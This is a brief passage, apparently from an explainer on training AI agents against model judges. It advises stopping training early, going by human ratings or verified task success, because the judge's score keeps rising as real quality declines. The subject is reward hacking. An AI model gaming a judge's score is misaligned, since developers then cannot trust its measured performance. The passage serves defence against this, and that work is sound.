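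The simplest defense is to stop training before the decline begins. The judge's own score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. In the experiment with reasoning judges, even the gold judge's score kept rising. The developer needs a measure that training hasn't influenced, such as human ratings or verified task success, and should keep the version of the agent that did best on it.
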